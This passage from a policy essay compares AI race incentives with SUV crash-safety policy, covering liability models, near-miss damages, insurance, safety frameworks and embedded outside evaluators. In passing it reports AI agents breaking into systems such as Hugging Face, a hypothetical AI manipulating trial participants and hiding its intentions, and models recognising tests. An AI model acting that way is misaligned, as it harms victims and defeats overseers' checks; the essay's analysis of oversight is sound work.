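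The suit over the Hugging Face hack is closer to the problem of external risk. The plaintiff, a public interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and violated California's computer crime law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

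Under a Californian law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. In this lawsuit, they accuse OpenAI of "knowingly" accessing the systems without permission, so it may matter what OpenAI knew. They allege that it knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

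The group suing OpenAI wants the court to stop the company's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could make OpenAI more careful, but it would not make the company pay for the harm its agents have already done.

### How much liability would make waiting worthwhile

A shared disaster doesn't deter the players in Tan's race model, but a separate payment that falls only on the player that launched would. Suppose a player that causes a disaster must also pay *P*. With the same symbols as before (*I* for the launch cost, *q* for the chance of safety, *V* for the prize and *D* for each player's loss in a disaster), launching is worth

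*qV* − (1 − *q*)(*D* + *P*) − *I*,

and waiting is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*. The player's own loss *D* still cancels out of the comparison, but *P* does not. Waiting is at least as good as launching when

*P* ≥ (*qV* − *I*) / (1 − *q*).

With an 80 percent chance of safety, a prize of 100 and a launch cost of 10, the threshold is 70 / 0.2 = 350. If a disaster costs each player 1,000, a player liable for 35 percent of that amount has no reason to launch first. If a disaster costs each player 10,000, liability for 3.5 percent is enough.

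A liability of 350 prevents this launch but would not prevent every launch that does more harm than good. The table shows how large the prize must be before a player launches, if each player loses 1,000 in a disaster.

| Liability for causing a disaster | Prize needed to launch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 350 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 |
| 2,000 | 512.5 |

With a liability of 1,000, players launch only if the prize justifies the risk to themselves. Raising the liability to 2,000 means the prize must also justify the risk to their rival. Tan therefore proposes a liability of 2*D*, the combined loss of both players.

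A corrective tax here would be *D*. Tan's figure is 2*D* because a player that expects its rival to launch anyway ignores its own loss as well as its rival's. The model also covers only the two players. If a disaster does further harm *E* to the public, the liability has to be 2*D* + *E*, and for AI companies *E* would probably be most of the total.

Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they launch and lose it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still discourage some launches.

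Tan's formula doesn't quite fit that proposal, because it assumes that the player pays only after a disaster. A smaller sum is enough to deter a player that is certain to lose its deposit. In the example, a deposit of 70 would discourage an uncertified launch as much as a liability of 350, and a deposit of 400 as much as a liability of 2,000. This makes the scheme more affordable but heavily dependent on the certifier's ability to recognise an unsafe system. Tan also warns that a developer might willingly give up the deposit if winning would give it lasting dominance.

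### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil uses an SUV to explain a gap in the law that also affects AI. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. A company that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed its model's safeguards to commit fraud, because the court would not ask whether releasing the model was reasonable.

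Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, so that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way. In 2024, Anthropic took a narrower position on a California bill, supporting liability for developers whose safety plans fell short of best practice and contributed to a catastrophe. Weil objects that even the best practices known may not be good enough. Strict liability would give a company a reason to delay a system it could not yet make safe.

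Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a company can pay at most $100 billion, a $10 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $100 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no working courts, or nobody left to sue.

Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't recruit enough participants honestly, manipulates people into joining. Patients who suffered side effects could sue, and the court would also charge the company for the risk that a similar system might hide its intentions until it could do far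 more damage.

Suppose, as in the earlier tax example, that a system has a 0.01 percent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a near miss happens every ten years on average. Punitive damages of $10 billion for each near miss would cost the company an average of $1 billion a year, the same as the corrective tax.

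If there are only 10 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each near miss would have to be $1 trillion. A company that could pay only $100 billion would then face an average cost of $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil accepts that near misses have to be common for the proposal to work against the largest risks, and nobody knows how common they are.

The break-in at Hugging Face resembles a near miss, because the agents did limited harm but more capable ones might do something similar on a much larger scale. A court would still have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was and how much harm it would have done. The court would have more evidence than a tax authority setting a rate in advance, but its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A lawsuit would also need a plaintiff, and Hugging Face has decided not to sue.

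Large penalties for near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic reviewed its test runs voluntarily and found break-ins that the victims had missed. If each discovery could have cost it billions of dollars, it would have had a strong reason not to look. The proposal would probably need mandatory reporting, or outside evaluators with access to companies' records.

Companies might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil replies that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but courts would also have to estimate how much those measures reduce the larger risk.

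Courts are unlikely to adopt the proposal by themselves. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

Liability also fails to cover the danger a developer can add to a race by publishing details that help others catch up. The leading companies may respond by rushing out careless products, and Weil notes that people harmed by those products could not realistically sue the company that published the details. Similarly, nobody can sue the first person on a street to buy a huge pickup for prompting the neighbours to buy bigger vehicles. This gap would matter less if every developer had to pay for the harm its own products caused, since each would then have a reason not to rush.

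Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability rules. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers put other people at risk. Weil's case is strong for harms that victims can detect and companies can afford to pay for. For catastrophes, it depends on how many near misses occur, so regulation is hard to replace.

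### What insurers could do and what they are doing

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A company could train or release such a system only if it could persuade an insurer to sell it a policy. This would restrain executives even if they thought near misses were unlikely. But an insurer that owes at most $50 billion has no more reason to worry about a $10 trillion disaster than about a $50 billion one. Similarly, a car insurer whose policy pays at most $25,000 has little reason to worry about the vehicle's weight.

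Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that these efforts could make AI developers safer than liability alone would, but probably only if the government intervenes.

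Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, so that each would share the cost of its rivals' accidents and want them to be careful, like the taxi company that owned every car in town. Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because a company that insures itself transfers no risk. American car insurance rules, by contrast, require nearly everyone to carry a very small amount of cover.

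During 2026, insurers moved away from covering AI. In August, they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and professional errors-and-omissions policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Many other policies don't mention AI, and a think tank warned that this silence could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

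These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI, and little is public about what cover frontier developers have or what they pay for it. A business without cover has more reason to be careful if it has money to lose. If it has none, its victims may get nothing, and no insurer will be checking how it uses AI.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a larger insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. That goal could conflict with Trout's. Insurance would serve both goals if it were cheap because insurers had made their customers safer. But if the government kept it cheap by absorbing the largest losses, adoption would speed up and the public would still bear the external risk.

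## Shared design standards

Car insurers have changed the design of heavy vehicles more than they have changed the premiums owners pay. In 2003 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, helped broker an agreement to make SUVs and pickups less dangerous to people in cars. Carmakers had to redesign the front ends so that a vehicle of the same weight would do less harm, but they did not have to make heavy vehicles lighter or sell fewer of them.

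### How carmakers changed their front ends

The front of a car contains structures that absorb crash energy by crumpling before the passenger compartment does. They work best when they meet the matching structures in the other vehicle. In older SUVs and pickups these structures were too high, so the larger vehicle could ride up over a car's bonnet. Regulators estimated that SUVs and pickups struck with the most force four to eight inches higher than cars did (Hakim 2003, *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for S.U.V. Safety*).

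Carmakers had long refused to work together on the problem. They changed course after Jeffrey Runge, head of the US road safety regulator, warned that the government would impose rules, though he preferred voluntary standards. Some executives told Hakim anonymously that they saw little choice. Claybrook (2003), speaking for the campaign group Public Citizen, argued in *Auto Industry’s Voluntary Safety Program for SUVs is a Ploy* that the industry wanted to avoid real change.

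That December, 15 manufacturers that together accounted for virtually all US vehicle sales made the commitment, according to The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003). Federal rules place a car's bumper zone 16 to 20 inches above the ground, and the agreement gave manufacturers two ways to match it. They could lower a light truck's main energy-absorbing structure so that at least half of the structure lay within the zone and covered at least half of it. Or they could add a second structure underneath, with its lower edge no more than 16 inches above the ground. In 2006 the industry added a requirement that this second structure withstand a force of 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes, within the first 400 mm of crushing. A separate part of the agreement covered side impacts and led carmakers to fit more airbags that protect the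 head.

All new light trucks had to comply by September 2009, except the heaviest trucks, models that sold in small numbers, and any vehicle whose manufacturer decided that it could not comply without becoming much less practical. Manufacturers certified their own vehicles. In the Canadian version of the agreement, they also gave Transport Canada a yearly list of compliant models, which it could publish, and had to supply supporting data on request.

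*NHTSA's Recent Test Program on Vehicle Compatibility* (Patel, Prasad and Mohan) reports that 81 percent of the light trucks covered by the agreement already complied in model year 2007. *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell 2012), which the regulator published, reports that manufacturers had certified all of them as compliant by model year 2010. IIHS dates the changes from 2009, but that was the deadline for compliance. A few models, including the Ford F-150 pickup, had met the criteria since model year 2000.

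### What changed on the road

In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in crashes with SUVs over 5,000 pounds than in crashes with other cars. In 2017–22, the difference was 20 percent, according to IIHS. Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* reports that pickups went from 2.5 to 1.9 times as deadly as cars.

Changes in weight explain little of the improvement in heavy SUVs, because both figures cover only SUVs over 5,000 pounds and the average car gained just 31 pounds between the two periods. Weight probably explains more of the improvement in SUVs as a whole, since the share over 5,000 pounds fell from nearly 11 percent to 7.4 percent. Pickups became less dangerous even though more of them were heavy.

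A longer comparison separates the effects of weight and design more directly. The table, from *Trends in aggressivity and driver risk for cars, SUVs, and pickups* (2019), shows how much more often SUVs and pickups killed the driver of a car they hit than other cars did.

| Vehicles compared | SUVs | Pickups |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 1989–92 | 132% more | 158% more |
| All weights, 2013–16 | 28% more | 159% more |
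| 3,500 to 4,000 pounds, 2013–16 | 4% less | 23% more |

By 2013–16, an SUV was no more dangerous to people in cars than a car of the same weight, and a light pickup was only slightly more dangerous. Most of the remaining danger from pickups therefore seems to come from their weight, though some may come from where people drive them. Pickups are more common in rural areas, where crashes tend to be more severe.

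IIHS attributes the recent improvement largely to the changes carmakers made under the agreement, but the dates make this doubtful. The 2011–16 figures cover vehicles that were one to four years old, so only those from model years 2007 to 2009 could have had the old front ends. If sales were the same each year, these vehicles make up a quarter of the sample. If at least 81 percent of them complied, fewer than one in 20 light trucks in the sample did not comply. Lower front ends therefore can't explain most of the fall from 90 to 20 percent. Stronger small cars are a more likely cause, and IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019) gives this explanation for earlier progress.

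Greenwell's study is a better test of the agreement itself. It compares the same models in the three model years before and after their manufacturers certified them, using crashes from the same calendar years. Deaths of people in the cars they hit fell by 8 percent, from 48.7 to 44.8 a year per million light trucks. These deaths fell by 17 percent in crashes with SUVs and rose by 5 percent in crashes with pickups, though the rise is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Greenwell concludes that some evidence shows the agreement saved lives, but not enough to be sure.

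An earlier study by the institute found a larger effect. Car drivers were 19 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes with light trucks that met the criteria, according to The Auto Channel's *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone* (2009). But that study compared models that met the criteria with models that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

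Greenwell could not explain why pickups did worse than SUVs, but part of the reason may be how they complied. Nearly all the pickups in the study complied by adding a second structure, while many of the large SUVs had a lower main structure. Patel and colleagues crashed three pickups with added structures into a Ford Focus, a small car. On a Ford F-250, the added beam reduced the injuries measured on the dummies in the Focus. The Honda Ridgeline and Chevrolet Silverado also met the strength requirement, but the dummies still recorded severe injuries. In a computer simulation, a small car fared slightly better when the Silverado's added structure was removed. A manufacturer could therefore comply without making its pickup any safer for people in the cars it hit.

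### Why carmakers kept to the agreement

The threat of regulation is the best-documented reason carmakers signed, and it probably helped keep them to their promise. Low cost is a plausible second reason. Hakim describes changing a vehicle's height as easier than making its front end less stiff, and some models needed no change, which suggests but doesn't prove that the cost was low.

The changes also took little away from buyers, who could still get the size, power and high seat of a large pickup. This too is an inference, though the exemption for vehicles that would become much less practical supports it.

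Manufacturers' compliance was fairly easy to check, because anyone can measure the height of a steel beam. An outside body, the institute, also wanted the agreement to succeed. Its president at the time, Brian O'Neill, said he would pull out if the talks became "a charade", and the institute later published death rates. There is no direct evidence that these rates influenced carmakers.

Finally, a carmaker lost little by complying even if its rivals did not. Its customers were as safe as before, and people in the cars they hit were safer whatever other manufacturers did. The companies therefore faced at most a mild prisoner's dilemma. The Canadian agreement lets a manufacturer leave on 90 days' notice if regulatory changes make its promises impracticable, but not because its rivals break theirs.

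### What AI companies promise if a rival goes ahead

The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety framework, in which a company explains how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such efforts are voluntary. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, some of these frameworks have clauses about rivals.

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats this commitment. The company dropped it when it rewrote the framework on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's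 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its word. But the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that earlier versions of the framework already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

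Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for some dangers, such as models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the industry. The gap is wider for models that could automate AI research. The industry standard would probably require security strong enough to resist some of the world's best-resourced attackers, while Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects and says it can't guarantee safety by itself.

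In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay such highly capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with even one careless rival, which is when competition is most likely to make a company cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but doesn't commit to one. It therefore promises restraint only when it would lose little by holding back or when everyone else is restrained. That is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, but it depends on Anthropic judging its rivals correctly, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so.

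OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar clauses in 2025. In the April version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind said in its February Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

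Anthropic's policy also lets the company argue that its models add little to the danger others already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, and the company must explain how it compares with its rivals.

The reasoning is valid for one company but can mislead a whole industry. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing the same disaster. With two companies, the total risk is 36 percent, and the third raises it to 48.8 percent. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only 12.8 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Those shares sum to 38.4 points, so no company counts the remaining 10 or so points of the total risk.

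These frameworks are also harder to check than the height of a beam. The bumper zone stayed the same throughout the carmakers' agreement, but Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In the latest version, the standard is mostly a "strong argument" that a model is safe rather than a list of specific controls. This is reasonable when nobody knows which controls future models will need, but experts could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong.

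### Whether competition has shortened safety tests

The most direct evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the tests, some of whom blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The report is fairly good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence that the tests became less thorough or that competition caused the cut.

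Expert opinion is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, because the experts surveyed were judging what might happen over the next five years rather than measuring how companies test their models. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied for the highest expected severity.

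Competition doesn't always decide when a company releases a model. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's rivals had not all done the same. But a pause in general release need not slow the development of models inside the company.

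The length of a test is also an imperfect measure of its quality. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. Tests of the same length may also be getting less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when someone is testing them. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A company that spent as long on testing as it did two years ago could therefore know less about its models.

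To find out whether competition shortens tests, researchers would need to know when testers received each model, what they did with it and when the company released it. They could then check whether tests were shorter when a rival was about to release something. No company publishes all of this, but people who work inside several companies could collect it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

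In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for AI than for cars, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been released.

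These arrangements could correct a weakness of the written frameworks. Under its policy, Anthropic has to seek an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company doesn't have to wait for them before deciding. Evaluators already inside the company can notice a problem earlier, including in a model it uses only internally.

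Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators lack a regulator's legal powers and depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Their main power is to publish, which works only if customers, employees or governments respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had no legal powers either, but it could buy cars and study public death records without a manufacturer's permission.

METR's presence in both companies may be especially useful because it could compare two leading developers, provided that its confidentiality agreements allowed it to publish the comparison. A company can easily judge its own safeguards by its own standards, but those safeguards may not meet another company's standards. O'Neill described a similar problem with vehicles in 2003, remarking that Volkswagen had shown how its vehicles lined up with other Volkswagens, but that there was "no guarantee" they would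 line up with Fords.

It will be hard to measure whether any of this prevents disasters. Greenwell's sample included 2,642 deaths, and the result was still uncertain. Catastrophes are far too rare for this kind of study, but evaluators could count smaller incidents, such as break-ins during tests, if every company recorded them the same way.

### Less harm from the same capability

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on both whether and how companies build it. A model that filters out requests for help with biological weapons can be as useful to most people as one that doesn't, and less dangerous. Such filters reduce the harm from a given level of capability, much as a lower front end reduces the harm from a vehicle of a given weight.

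But unlike a steel beam in a vehicle, an AI safeguard can fail because people look for ways around it. They can also choose which model to use in an attack. Suppose three equally popular models cause equal harm, and two of the companies add safeguards that prevent 90 percent of it. If the harm comes from accidents, the total falls by 60 percent. The same would be true of vehicles, because nobody chooses which one will hit them. If the harm comes from determined criminals, they can all switch to the third model, and the total may not fall at all.

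A company therefore has a better excuse for copying its rivals' standards on misuse than on accidents. The closest match to the crash agreement may be a standard for keeping AI agents contained during tests. Good containment protects outsiders whatever rivals do and takes nothing away from customers, and an embedded evaluator could check it. It would also directly address the break-ins of 2026.

Standards can affect the race itself, and cars and AI differ in this respect. If heavy cars are less dangerous to others, drivers have less reason to buy one for protection. In the two-driver example, suppose that a better front end on heavy cars cuts the cost to a light car's driver from 7 to 5.5 when the other car is heavy. The advantage of choosing a heavy car over a light one when the other driver has a heavy car then falls from 2 to 0.5. Both drivers would still buy heavy cars, but a fee above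 1 would now be enough to stop them, instead of a fee above 2.

AI developers share the danger they create, so a standard that reduces it can strengthen their incentive to push ahead. Suppose that better safeguards lower each developer's expected loss by 0.5 if one of them pushes ahead and by 1 if both do. A developer that pushes ahead alone now loses 2.5 and its rival loses 6.5, while each loses 4 if both push ahead. Both lose less than they would have without the standard. But the advantage of pushing ahead over holding back rises from 1 to 1.5 if the rival holds back, and from 2 to 2.5 if the rival pushes ahead. A fee on pushing ahead would have to exceed 2.5 to stop the race. Safeguards that protect only outsiders would not have this effect, because they leave the developers' own losses unchanged.
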